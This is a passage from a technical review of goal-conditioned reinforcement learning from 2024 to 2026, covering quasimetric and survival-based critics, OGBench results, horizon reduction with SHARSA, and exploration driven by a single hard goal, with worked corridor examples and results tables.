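This also explains why the triangle inequality still holds when outcomes are random. If an agent goes to a waypoint and then to the goal, its first-arrival value is the product of the values for the two legs. The best policy does at least as well, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Dividing by −log γ converts the distance into steps. At γ = 0.9, walking from cell 4 to cell 7 counts as three steps. The jump has a first-arrival value of 0.09, so it counts as log 0.09 / log 0.9 = 22.9 steps. The agent should therefore walk. At γ = 0.99, the same jump counts as 230 steps. The discount factor sets how many extra steps the agent will accept to avoid a risk.

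The distance that a contrastive critic learns is less useful than this definition, because it reflects how the recorded agents behaved rather than the best possible policy. Myers and colleagues therefore transfer it to a quasimetric network, which can shorten a distance if the data contain the pieces of a better route. They report that the method joined such pieces in controlled tests. On a 111-dimensional locomotion task, it was competitive with earlier methods after they accounted for network size.

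### From near goals to far ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach argue in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that if the triangle inequality extends short distances to long ones, an agent might train only on near goals and still reach distant ones. In the corridor, the right action from cell 4 is the same whether the goal is cell 5 or cell 10. A policy that always acts towards a distant goal as it would towards a waypoint on the shortest route only needs to be good at reaching waypoints.

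For this to work, the agent must already take the best routes to near goals, and the distances must add up exactly along the shortest route to a far one. A quasimetric network doesn't guarantee the second condition, because the triangle inequality rules out distances that are too long but not ones that are too short. A network could put cell 10 two steps from both cell 3 and cell 5 without violating the inequality, and an agent in cell 4 would then have no reason to go right. The network has to learn the correct distances in training, either by pushing states apart or by fitting recorded travel times.

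Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, fit travel times. They combine a quasimetric network with bootstrapping over many steps at once. The program takes a state s, an action a and a waypoint w that the recorded agent reached k steps later, and moves its estimate for a goal g towards

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ^k × e^(−d(w, g)).

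In the main simulated tests, k is set to 1 20% of the time. Otherwise, the program draws k from a distribution with a mean of about 20 steps, then caps it so that the waypoint doesn't lie beyond the goal in the recording. With single-step updates, information about a goal 4,000 steps away must pass through 4,000 estimates, each with its own error. Longer updates reduce the number of estimates to a few hundred. If the recorded agent took a detour to the waypoint, k overestimates the distance, but the triangle inequality can correct this when another recording contains a shorter route.

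A second part of the loss pushes the distance from a state s to any state-action pair (s, a) towards zero. The triangle inequality then makes d(s, g) no larger than the distance to g after the best action.

This design handles random outcomes better than Quasimetric RL does. The update averages e^(−d) over outcomes, so a jump that usually fails gets a long distance. Training also pairs each action with every goal in the batch, most of them from other trajectories, so few goals depend on the action's outcome. This avoids most of hindsight's bias. The learned policy is guaranteed only to be at least as good as the one that collected the data, and only in a finite environment where the data include every action in every state.

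Zheng and colleagues tested the method on *OGBench* and added a "colossal" maze, 50% larger than the giant maze in each dimension, where routes take up to 4,000 steps. The "short" recordings in the next table cover at most 4 metres each, so the agent never sees a whole route. Scores are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive distances | HIQL | Multistep distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
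| point in giant maze, short recordings | 50 | 8 | 0 | 59 |
| four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 35 |
| four-legged robot, colossal maze, long recordings | 0 | 23 | 0 | 49 |
| four-legged robot, colossal maze, short recordings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 0 | 5 | 13 | 47 |
| arm with several objects, camera images | 5 | 16 | 50 | 38 |

The colossal maze with short recordings is the best evidence for horizon generalisation, since no other method succeeded in more than 0.5% of attempts there. The method still failed in almost three-quarters of its attempts. Quasimetric RL did well with a simple moving point but failed with a robot that must also control its legs. The triangle inequality alone is evidently not enough when the short distances are hard to learn. HIQL remained better on several manipulation tasks with camera images.

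The multistep updates were essential. With the humanoid in the giant maze and short recordings, the full method succeeded 26.5% of the time. It never succeeded with k fixed at 1, and it succeeded 1.7% of the time with k fixed at 50. Dropping or replacing the second part of the loss reduced the success rate to between 7.9% and 11.3%.

The improvement over earlier methods on this task is about fourfold, rather than the tenfold stated in the text, because the next best method scores 6.3% in the paper's results table. Three of the competing methods also have identical scores on three unrelated tasks in that table. This looks like a copying error, so those comparisons need checking and are not included in the table above.

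Zheng and colleagues trained policies for a real robot arm on recordings of one simple task each, such as putting a banana on a plate. They then gave the robot a single image of the final result and tested whether it could do several such tasks in a row. Temporal representation alignment, in the last column, trains matching representations of states and goals but doesn't otherwise improve on the recorded behaviour.

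| Successes in 15 trials | Imitation | IQL | Multistep distances | Representation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move one object | 5 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| move two objects | 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| move three objects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| move four objects | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| open a drawer | 10 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| open a drawer and put an object in it | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

If each object had an independent 80% chance of success, the robot would succeed with two objects 64% of the time and with four 41% of the time. It came close to this with two objects, at 67%, but succeeded only 13% of the time with four. Something besides accumulated errors on individual objects therefore seems to cause failures in long sequences, though 15 trials aren't enough to identify it. The policy still completed combinations that no recording contained, without a separate planner to choose subgoals.

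### Predicting the whole distribution of arrival times

A distance reduces time and risk to one number. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the probability of reaching the goal at each future step. The method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last.

The value follows directly from these probabilities. Suppose the agent pays 1 for every step until it arrives, with later payments discounted as usual. It pays at step t only if it hasn't yet arrived, which has probability P(T > t), so

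V(s, g) = −Σ γ^t × P(T > t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If arrival takes exactly T steps, the payments add up to 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ). Averaging over T gives

V(s, g) = −(1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ),

which ranks actions exactly as the first-arrival value does. In the corridor, the walk from cell 4 to cell 7 has a value of −2.71. The jump costs 1 for the first step and then has a 90% chance of never arriving, in which case the later payments add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Its value is therefore −(1 + 0.9 × 9) = −9.1, and the agent should walk.

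The network predicts a hazard h(t), the probability of arriving at step t if the agent hasn't arrived before. If 20 of 100 attempts arrive at the first step and 40 of the remaining 80 at the second, the hazards are 0.2 and 0.5. The probability of not having arrived is 0.8 after the first step and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after the second. Training maximises the probability that the network assigns to the recorded arrival times. Training also uses censored observations, which are attempts that stop after c steps without arriving, because they show that arrival takes more than c steps.

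This treatment assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the arrival time. That is true of a time limit but not of a fall into a pit, because the agent would never have arrived. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues leave such failures to future work.

They tested the critic with HIQL's two policies, so the methods in the last two columns of the next table differ mainly in their value function. The scores are success rates in per cent.

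| Task | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL | HIQL | Survival critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 1 | 3 | 12 | 81 |
| four-legged robot, giant maze, long recordings | 14 | 16 | 65 | 74 |
| the same with camera images | 0 | 47 | 6 | 61 |
| four-legged robot, large maze, short recordings | 18 | 11 | 67 | 31 |
| four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
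| four-legged robot, maze with random teleporters | 35 | 53 | 36 | 50 |

The survival critic works best when the recordings contain long routes. It succeeded 81% of the time with the humanoid, compared with 47% for multistep distances. With short recordings in the giant maze, it never succeeded, while multistep distances reached 35%. The survival critic learns from arrival times within each recording and has no way to join two recordings.

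The teleporter maze directly tests how methods handle random dynamics. Quasimetric RL and HIQL, which give lucky outcomes too much credit, did worse there than the two methods that learn from how often the agent arrives. That advantage disappeared with short recordings, where all the better methods scored between 36% and 39%.

Part of the gain over contrastive RL came from the policies. When both critics trained the same single policy, the survival critic scored 45% to contrastive RL's 7% with the humanoid in the giant maze, but 43% to contrastive RL's 50% with the four-legged robot. The survival critic did better in the giant humanoid maze than in the large one, where it scored 66%. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues suspect this is because the giant maze's dataset has twice as many steps.

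### Staying at the goal

Survival RL, the online version, changes the event that the critic predicts from reaching the goal to staying there for k consecutive steps. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average time at the goal in an episode of H steps:

time at goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − average time until success).

Here p is the highest probability, across all later steps, that an agent is outside the target region after it has succeeded. For the humanoid, p stayed near 1 when k was 8 or less and fell to 0.43 at k = 32. For a robot arm pushing a cube, k = 4 was enough to bring p down to 0.30, because a cube stays where it is while a humanoid has to keep its balance.

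A test of longer horizons used a maze four times as large in each dimension and a billion training steps. Survival RL still succeeded in more than 80% of attempts, compared with fewer than 30% for contrastive RL. Survival RL failed on the hardest pushing task, where the arm rarely touched the cube during exploration.

### ChronoSRL

*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) combines temporal distances with a survival critic. If the agent reached a goal after τ steps, training moves the distance between the two encodings towards −τ log γ. Training also pushes goals that the agent didn't reach, and most goals from other trajectories, at least 1,000 steps away. The method uses the same encodings to predict when the agent will reach the goal and how much time it will spend near it. The policy maximises a combination of these predictions.

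The method doesn't minimise the distance, because the distance is measured only from successful attempts. In Bohlinger and Peters's example, two actions each take 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their distances are equal, but with γ = 0.999 and a window of 1,000 steps, their survival values are −226 and −587, so the critic ranks the reliable action higher. In the paper's experiments, a policy that followed the distance alone didn't learn at all.

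The window introduces its own distortion. The critic adds no penalty after step 1,000, so never arriving is penalized the same as arriving at step 1,000. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain arrival after 900 steps and a gamble that either arrives at once or never does. The gamble would need about a 41% chance of success to be the better choice without the window, but only about 6% with it.

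ChronoSRL also has the same bias towards lucky outcomes as hindsight methods, because it takes 85% of its training goals from later in the same trajectory. Modelling the full distribution doesn't remove this bias if the training examples over-represent lucky outcomes.

Bohlinger and Peters compared ChronoSRL with Survival RL and two contrastive methods on seven simulated navigation and walking tasks. With eight or more layers, ChronoSRL typically matched the strongest competitor's final performance in less than a third of the training. In four mazes, an eight-layer version reached the goal in at least 98% of episodes, compared with 34% to 92% for the others. All methods trained for 100 million steps, fewer than earlier work used on the hardest mazes, so the results are better evidence of how fast each method learns than of what it can eventually learn.

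In one maze, the learned distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the agent itself still needed, rather than the shortest possible number. The time-at-goal prediction mattered most for the humanoid. Without that prediction, the humanoid often fell after arriving, so it spent about 40% less time at the goal.

Bohlinger and Peters also trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow commanded speeds. ChronoSRL's error in forward speed was 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the other goal-reaching methods and 0.07 for PPO with a hand-written reward. They still had to supply a basic trotting gait and penalties for undesirable movements, and the method counts these penalties as extra time. Even so, the robot walked backwards to goal positions until they added a cost for that. A simulated humanoid never learned to walk stably. ChronoSRL also failed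 on tasks where an arm has to move an object, because the object rarely moved during training and the critic therefore had few arrival times to learn from.

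## 2024 to 2026: tests of long horizons and large state spaces on fixed data

*OGBench* is a shared benchmark for HIQL, SAW and the newer distance-based critics. A method can score badly on it because the goal is many steps away, because there are too many arrangements of objects to record, or because the data lack something the agent needs. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others, though researchers often call them all long-horizon problems.

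### What OGBench separates

Park and colleagues built the benchmark from 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. Three environments are mazes, for a moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In a fourth, the four-legged robot dribbles a football. In three more, a robot arm stacks cubes, operates a drawer and a window, or solves a button puzzle. In the last, the agent draws pictures with brushes whose "powders" behave like sand, fire or plants. Park and colleagues ran six existing methods on the benchmark: imitation, two versions of IQL, quasimetric RL, contrastive RL and HIQL.

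Many tasks come in versions that differ in one respect. The next table gives launch scores, in per cent, for the four-legged robot in the large maze and in four variations of that maze.

| Version | HIQL | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| large maze, long recordings | 91 | 83 | 75 |
| maze twice the size | 65 | 16 | 14 |
| short recordings only | 67 | 11 | 18 |
| random teleporters | 42 | 53 | 35 |
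| camera images | 53 | 84 | 0 |

Contrastive RL does as well from camera images as from exact positions, but it loses most of its success when no recording covers a whole route. HIQL is the best method on short recordings, but teleporters in the maze reduce its success more than they reduce contrastive RL's. A robot that enters a teleporter comes out at one of three exits at random, and one of them is a dead end, so a robot whose critic overvalues lucky outcomes will walk into teleporters. An average over all five versions would hide these differences.

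The longest maze task uses a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom in the giant maze. To collect the data, one program chose waypoints towards a random place in the maze, and a trained walking policy followed them with noise added to its actions. When the humanoid arrived, the program picked another place. The agent being tested gets only these recordings, and must learn from them both how to walk and which way to turn, on routes of up to 3,000 steps. In the version with short recordings, each covers at most four cells of the maze, and the agent may have to join up to eight of them.

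### A puzzle with 16.8 million arrangements

The button puzzle is a physical version of the game Lights Out. Pressing a button changes its colour and the colours of the buttons directly above, below, left and right of it. The recordings show an arm pressing random buttons, and the agent must produce a given pattern of colours.

This is awkward even with a row of three buttons. To change only the left button's colour, the arm has to press the middle and right buttons. Pressing the middle one changes all three colours, and pressing the right one then changes the middle and right colours back. After the first press, two buttons have the wrong colour instead of one, so the number of wrong colours is a poor measure of progress.

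Each button has two colours, so n buttons have 2^n configurations. The table shows this growth alongside the best launch scores, in per cent, from exact positions and from camera images.

| Grid | Configurations | Best score, exact positions | Best score, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 95 | 73 |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 26 | 60 |
| 4 × 5 | 1,048,576 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 × 6 | 16,777,216 | 12 | 15 |

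The largest grid has about 280 trillion pairs of starting and goal configurations, but no solution needs more than 24 presses, because pressing a button twice cancels out and the order of presses doesn't matter. The longest puzzle task takes about 800 steps, roughly a quarter of the longest maze route. An agent that learned what each button does could solve any of these grids from 24 facts, instead of needing millions of recordings to see every configuration.

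Each added cube also multiplies the number of possible arrangements. When the benchmark launched, the best score from exact positions was 68% with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and zero with four. From camera images, the best scores were 89%, 39%, 21% and 14%.

### Launch scores and later ones

The launch results are outdated for some tasks and still current for others. The next table compares the best launch scores, in per cent, with the best later ones from SAW, multistep distances and the survival critic. The agent received exact positions except where the table mentions camera images.

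| Task | Best at launch | Later score | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 12 | 81 | survival critic, 2026 |
| humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 3 | 27 | multistep distances, 2025 |
| four-legged robot, giant maze, long recordings | 65 | 74 | survival critic, 2026 |
| four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 2 | 35 | multistep distances, 2025 |
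| four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images | 47 | 61 | survival critic, 2026 |
| four-legged robot, maze with teleporters | 53 | 50 | survival critic, 2026 |
| arm with drawer, window and buttons | 51 | 63 | SAW, 2025 |
| arm with three cubes | 4 | 4 | SAW, 2025 |

The largest gains are in mazes. The score on the three-cube task with exact positions as input hasn't changed, although that task takes far fewer steps than the humanoid maze.

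### A thousand times more data

A method might fail on these tasks only because it has too little data. To test this, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps, the largest 1,000 times the usual size. The tasks were the giant humanoid maze, the puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and a new task with eight cubes.

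They also removed other possible causes of failure. The agent received exact positions instead of images, and each goal contained only the features that counted for success. They dropped test goals that might require the agent to go beyond the data. These changes make the tasks easier than the original versions in some respects, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

The four methods were IQL, contrastive RL, an actor-critic method that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones (SAC+BC), and imitation with a flow model. A flow model turns random noise into an action through a series of small learned steps, so it can represent several good actions without averaging them.

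None of the four methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps. All four failed completely with eight cubes, and their success on the other tasks often levelled off far below 100%. The recorded data was probably not the cause, because with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally kept improving as they were given more data from the same scripts.

Larger networks didn't remove the ceiling either. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual number, which took eight days. The larger networks did somewhat better on some tasks but didn't master them, and performance sometimes fell during training. Wang and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from deeper networks on fixed data. Transformers, more expressive policies, ten critics instead of two, and different learning rates also failed to remove the ceiling. Larger batches,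 five times as much training, and a penalty on large weights each helped in the humanoid maze, but not with the puzzles or cubes.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can't rule out a better combination of settings, but they argue that a method that needs an impractical amount of computation still has a scaling problem.

### How bootstrapping errors add up

Their explanation is that bootstrapping adds a new error at every step back from the goal. Suppose the critic estimates the number of steps remaining, and each update adds an error of 0.1 steps in the same direction. One step from the goal, the estimate is off by 0.1 steps. Two steps away it is off by 0.2, and 4,095 steps away it is off by about 410.

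A critic that always takes the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Its errors are therefore mostly overestimates, which add up, whereas many random errors would cancel.

Multi-step returns reduce the number of updates, as multistep distances do. Instead of moving the estimate towards one reward plus the next estimate, training uses n recorded rewards:

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n−1) + γ^n Q(s_(t+n), a′, g),

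where a′ is the action the policy would choose after those n steps. With n = 64, a distance of 4,095 steps requires 64 updates instead of 4,095. If each still adds an error of 0.1, the total is 6.4 steps.

Park and colleagues tested this in a simulated combination lock, a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the other returns it to the start. The task has no objects to arrange, and the data cover every state and action, so it isolates the effect of the number of steps. As the lock got longer, success fell faster with ordinary Q-learning than with a 64-step version.

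They also measured the training error, which is the difference between an estimate and its target, and the true error, which is the difference between an estimate and the actual number of steps remaining. The target is itself partly an estimate. The two versions had similar training errors, but the ordinary one had much larger true errors, which grew with distance from the goal. A critic can therefore have a low training error while its long-range estimates are badly wrong. In the example above, every estimate differs from its target by only 0.1 steps, even where the true error is 410. Larger networks and slower learning helped the ordinary version little or not at all.

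The success rates are weaker evidence than the true errors because the datasets differed. The 64-step version trained on runs of 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. A wrong action in the first state adds only one extra step, but in these data 63 more wrong actions always follow it, so by the paper's formula it appears to add 64. This larger gap makes it easier for the 64-step critic to distinguish right actions from wrong ones, even before any reduction in accumulated error. Park and colleagues also tried the ordinary version on the 64-step data, and it did worse than on its own data. The 64-step version can't use the ordinary data, which contain only single steps.

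### Shorter horizons for the policy

Even with a perfect critic, the policy would have a difficult function to learn. In a maze, the right first step towards a distant goal depends on the entire layout, but for a nearby subgoal it depends mostly on the walls close by. Park and colleagues therefore distinguish the value horizon (the number of updates between the goal and the current state) from the policy horizon (the distance to the target that the policy receives). HIQL shortens only the policy horizon, because its value function still learns one step at a time.

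In the billion-step experiments, they changed these separately. Giving SAC+BC multi-step returns raised the best performance it could reach on many of the tasks, with the same network and otherwise the same training objective. This is the best evidence on the realistic tasks that the value horizon matters. Splitting imitation into two levels also helped considerably, but on different tasks. Imitation has no critic, so smaller bootstrapping errors can't explain that improvement. With eight cubes, methods with a single-level policy struggled to succeed at all.

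### SHARSA

Park and colleagues then combined both remedies in a method called SHARSA, which they kept deliberately simple. It repeats four training steps:

1. The program draws a stretch of n steps from the recordings and a goal g.
2. An upper policy learns by imitation to propose the state at the end of the stretch, given the state at its beginning and g.
3. A lower policy learns by imitation to repeat the first action of the stretch, given its first and last states.
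4. A critic learns how good that last state is as a subgoal on the way to g. Its target is the n recorded rewards plus the discounted value of the last state.

The critic uses SARSA, a form of bootstrapping that estimates how well the recorded behaviour does, without searching for the best continuation. To act, the agent draws several subgoals from the upper policy, keeps the one the critic rates highest, and uses the lower policy to pick an action towards it. In the corridor of ten cells, an agent in cell 4 with cell 10 as its goal might draw cells 1, 4 and 7, and a good critic would rate cell 7 highest.

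A common alternative to choosing subgoals from samples is to adjust a proposed subgoal gradually in the direction that raises its value. With discrete states, this can produce subgoals that don't exist, because a button in the puzzle can't be 60% red. When Park and colleagues replaced sampling with gradual adjustment, performance fell, especially in the puzzles. Replacing SARSA with IQL brought no benefit.

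A variant called double SHARSA also draws several actions from the lower policy and picks one with a second critic. Between them, SHARSA and double SHARSA were the only methods with more than trivial success on all four tasks, but they didn't master all four. More data didn't always improve the score. Using two levels reduces the build-up of errors but doesn't remove it.

### Steps, combinations and gaps in the data

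The combination lock is difficult only because it is long, but the cube and puzzle tasks also have far more states than any dataset could contain. Eight cubes can be arranged in 100 places, with no two in the same place, in about 7.5 million billion ways. A billion recorded steps can include at most one in 7.5 million of these arrangements.

The puzzles are closer to the limit. The largest manipulation datasets contain about 10 million separate movements, such as button presses. If every press left the grid in a random configuration, 10 million presses would cover nearly all configurations of the 20-button grid but only about 45% of those of the 24-button grid. On the larger grid, the agent has to work out what a press does in configurations missing from the dataset.

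This makes the comparison between two cubes and eight less conclusive. Adding six cubes increases the number of steps and multiplies the number of possible arrangements. The experiment doesn't show whether the two-level policy succeeds with eight cubes because its subgoal is nearer or because it can deal with one cube and leave the other seven alone.

Gaps in the data can make a method fail even on a short task with one object. In the OGBench paper, Park and colleagues varied the random noise in the recorded actions of an arm moving a single cube. A trained agent succeeded 99% of the time with a suitable amount of noise and 6% of the time without any. Data from a script that always grasps perfectly contain no examples of correcting a slightly misplaced gripper, which a trained agent sometimes has to do. Multi-step returns can't supply the missing experience. New combinations are a milder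 problem because the agent has at least seen each button or cube change on its own.

### What horizon reduction costs

These results all come from simulation, with scripted recordings and goals given in a convenient form. Real datasets are rarely a thousand times larger than a standard one, and a robot that relies on cameras isn't given a list of the features that count for success. The tests are good evidence that some methods fail even under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence that SHARSA would succeed under realistic ones.

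Shortening the horizon also adds settings to choose, including n and the number of subgoals SHARSA draws. Using a large n assumes that the recorded agent acted sensibly for n steps. Suppose an agent in cell 4 of the corridor correctly goes right, then wastes two steps before reaching cell 7. It arrives after five steps, so with n = 5 its first action receives a value of 0.9⁵ = 0.590, the same as going left first and then straight to the goal. The multi-step return undervalues a good action because of a later mistake, while one-step bootstrapping could still find its true value of 0.729.

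Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, address this with a network that predicts the state the current policy, rather than the recorded agent, would reach after any chosen number of steps. The critic can then use predictions many steps ahead without copying the recorded mistakes. The network learns to predict n + 1 steps ahead from its own prediction for n steps, so errors can now build up in the predictions. To limit this, they begin training with short horizons, cap the longest ones, and sometimes use recorded actions instead of the policy's.

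They report an average success rate 14% higher than that of the strongest competitor on 100 OGBench tasks. But their policy maximises a reward and takes no goal as input. OGBench supports this with versions of its tasks that fix one goal and add a reward for it. A user with a new goal would have to retrain the policy, so this result isn't comparable with the launch scores.

Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, keeps the goal as an input and uses neither a subgoal policy nor multi-step returns. The method uses an auxiliary value function to find later states in a recording that seem to bring the agent closer to the goal, and adds a reward at those states so that the critic receives useful feedback long before the goal. Zhang reports better average results than goal-conditioned IQL and results competitive with two-level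 methods.

Like SAW's results, this suggests that the agent doesn't need a hierarchy when it acts. It gives little reason to avoid shortening the horizon, since the added rewards reduce the distance between an action and its feedback. The method also depends on the auxiliary value function to estimate progress towards distant goals, and long horizons make such estimates unreliable. Explicit hierarchies remain in use. Gireesh and colleagues use a slow diffusion model for subgoals and a faster flow model for the movements between them, and also test on OGBench.

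### What a fair comparison needs

Competing methods should receive the same recordings and the same description of the goal, because the goal description alone can make a method score below its ability. HIQL solved the 3 × 3 puzzle 12% of the time from exact states but 73% from camera images, even though images should make the task harder. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is how HIQL learned to compress subgoals, so its low score from exact states is weak evidence about how it handles long horizons.

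The number of test goals also matters. On an older benchmark with a single start and goal in the large maze, a version of IQL beat quasimetric RL 64% to 37% on one dataset. On OGBench's five start-goal pairs in the same maze, quasimetric RL won 75% to 34%. The datasets also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal, but one route is too few to rank methods that are supposed to reach any state.

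The methods being compared should also match in network size, training time and tuning effort. A method with a horizon setting has an advantage if its designers tune that setting for every task while the other methods keep their defaults. Reporting results for several values of n would show how much they depend on it.

Researchers would have to vary one difficulty at a time to find out which one a method overcomes. The 24-button puzzle suits this because each configuration has exactly one shortest set of presses. From any start, 24 configurations are one press away, 10,626 are four presses away and about 2.7 million are twelve presses away. Researchers could test at each distance to change the number of steps while keeping the grid and the data the same. They could also measure how well the agent handles new combinations by leaving some configurations out of the recordings and using them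 as goals at each distance.

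## 2024 to 2026: deeper networks and exploration without reward

Without a fixed dataset, an agent has to reach distant goals by itself before it can learn from them. This takes a lot of experience, and slow simulators used to limit how much researchers could collect. Faster simulation has eased that limit since 2024. Researchers have also found that an agent can explore usefully while pursuing a single goal it has never reached, and that very deep networks can learn tasks at which networks of ordinary depth fail.

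### Ten million steps in ten minutes

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, released JaxGCRL, a benchmark and code base for online training. It keeps the physics simulation, stored experience and training on a single graphics card. Ten million steps with a simulated four-legged robot take about ten minutes, up to 22 times faster than with the 2022 code for contrastive RL.

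The benchmark has eight types of environment. The easiest is a two-part arm that reaches for a point. In harder ones, the four-legged robot pushes a ball to a target or shoves a block out of its way, and a humanoid walks to a target. The agent always receives exact positions instead of camera images.

In runs of 50 million steps, contrastive RL did better than hindsight replay and PPO in most environments, and it was the only method to learn something useful in all of them. But its success rates were low with the humanoid and the block. Even with 300 million steps and larger networks, its success rate reached only about 40% in the ball task and in one of the larger mazes.

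Bortkiewicz and colleagues also varied network size. Wider and deeper networks generally did better, but at a width of 1,024 units, adding layers stopped helping. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard range, let the largest network keep improving.

### One hard goal

Skew-Fit and similar methods give the agent varied goals, or goals of intermediate difficulty, so that it can progress to hard ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead give the agent the same hard goal, such as a block lying in the other bin, whenever it gathers data. The rest of contrastive RL stays the same, so the critic and the policy still train on many relabelled goals.

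Liu and colleagues initially expected this to work badly. The critic has no data about the goal until the agent reaches it, so the critic's values for that goal should be meaningless. Nothing else in the method encourages exploration.

They tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks and one spiral maze. They also ran a policy that acts at random to measure how difficult the tasks were.

| Task | Random policy | Single-goal agent's first success, on average |
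|---|---|---|
| put a lid on a box | 0 successes in 600,000 episodes | episode 3,197 |
| move a block to the other bin | 0 in 600,000 | episode 9,329 |
| put a peg in a hole | 0 in 600,000 | episode 15,895 |
| cross a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 | episode 11,724 |

The agent learned intermediate skills before it succeeded. With the block, it first learned to move its hand, then to nudge the block and finally to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it tried fewer new object positions. Agents with different random seeds found different solutions. One pressed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and set it down gently.

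A second agent practised on a range of easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen. The single-goal agent did considerably better on all four tasks. The choice of algorithm also mattered. SAC, a standard actor-critic method, rarely reached the same single goal, with or without hindsight replay, and even with a hand-written reward for progress. RIS, the 2021 subgoal method, made progress only in the spiral maze.

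When Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on the hard goal, its performance fell, which suggests that the method does not work simply by specialising in that goal. Exploration also became ineffective when they replaced the critic's two separate encoders with one network that takes the state, action and goal together. For that test they had to reduce the batch size from 256 to 32 in both versions. They concluded that the encodings drive exploration but could not explain how.

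### Why an unreached goal can guide the agent

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. The critic's score is φ(s, a)·ψ(g), the dot product of its two encodings. Contrastive training pulls φ(s, a) towards the encodings of the states that tend to follow. If φ(s, a) equals their average, then

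φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f)·ψ(g)],

where s_f is a future state. The policy therefore seeks states whose encodings resemble the goal's, whether or not those states are anywhere near the goal.

At the start of training, all states have similar encodings, so they all resemble the goal. The critic then learns to tell the visited states apart. The part their encodings share doesn't help with this, and because each encoding has a fixed length, the shared part leaves less room for differences. Training removes the shared part, and the visited states stop resembling the goal. Unfamiliar states still resemble it, so the policy goes there next. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal is a true future state of every state along the route. Those states therefore come to resemble the goal again, and the agent repeats the route.

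Suppose an agent starts in cell 4 of the corridor with cell 10 as its goal, and every cell starts with a similarity of 0.9 to the goal. After the agent spends many steps in cells 3 to 5, their similarity drops to 0.1. Cells 2 and 6, which it has barely visited, are still close to 0.9, so leaving the familiar cells scores higher than staying. The agent is as likely to go left as right, because the similarities don't show which direction cell 10 is in.

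Bastankhah and colleagues tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. They replaced the neural networks with a table that holds one vector per state, and gave the agent the true rules of movement. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most became the least similar to the goal. Afterwards, the relationship reversed. When they replaced the vectors with a separate number for each pair of state and goal, the agent needed about 100 times as much data. This kind of exploration therefore doesn't require a neural network, but it does require state encodings shared across goals.

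They also changed encodings by hand in a four-room maze. When they gave one patch of floor the goal's encoding, the agent was drawn to the patch, often detouring to it even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's encoding, the agent avoided the room and found another route.

These interventions are good evidence that similarity to the goal steers the agent. The explanation of how that similarity falls is less complete. The proof holds the goal's encoding fixed, covers only regions without the goal, and puts no useful limit on how long exploration takes. The experiments used small mazes and puzzles instead of the robot arm. An earlier test by Liu and colleagues also fits the theory poorly. They gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, and it headed towards the goal, got stuck and left many places unvisited. According to the theory,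 those places should have become more attractive as the agent's surroundings grew familiar.

### A team with one goal

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave a whole team a single goal. Each agent runs a copy of the same policy and observes only its own surroundings. The critic learns which group states tend to follow an agent's actions.

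Nimonkar and colleagues tested their method mainly on battles from the video game StarCraft II, in a simplified simulator, with the goal of reducing total enemy health to zero. In four of the five battles, it was the only one of three methods to win at all. In the fifth, it won about three times as often as MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In one battle, they also compared it with two methods that generate subgoals. After 5 million steps, their method won 60% of the time, while the other two hardly ever won.

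In that battle, the units first fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy destroyed them. Later they stood still and fired. By 2 million steps they had tried several strategies but had not yet won, and by 4 million they were concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time.

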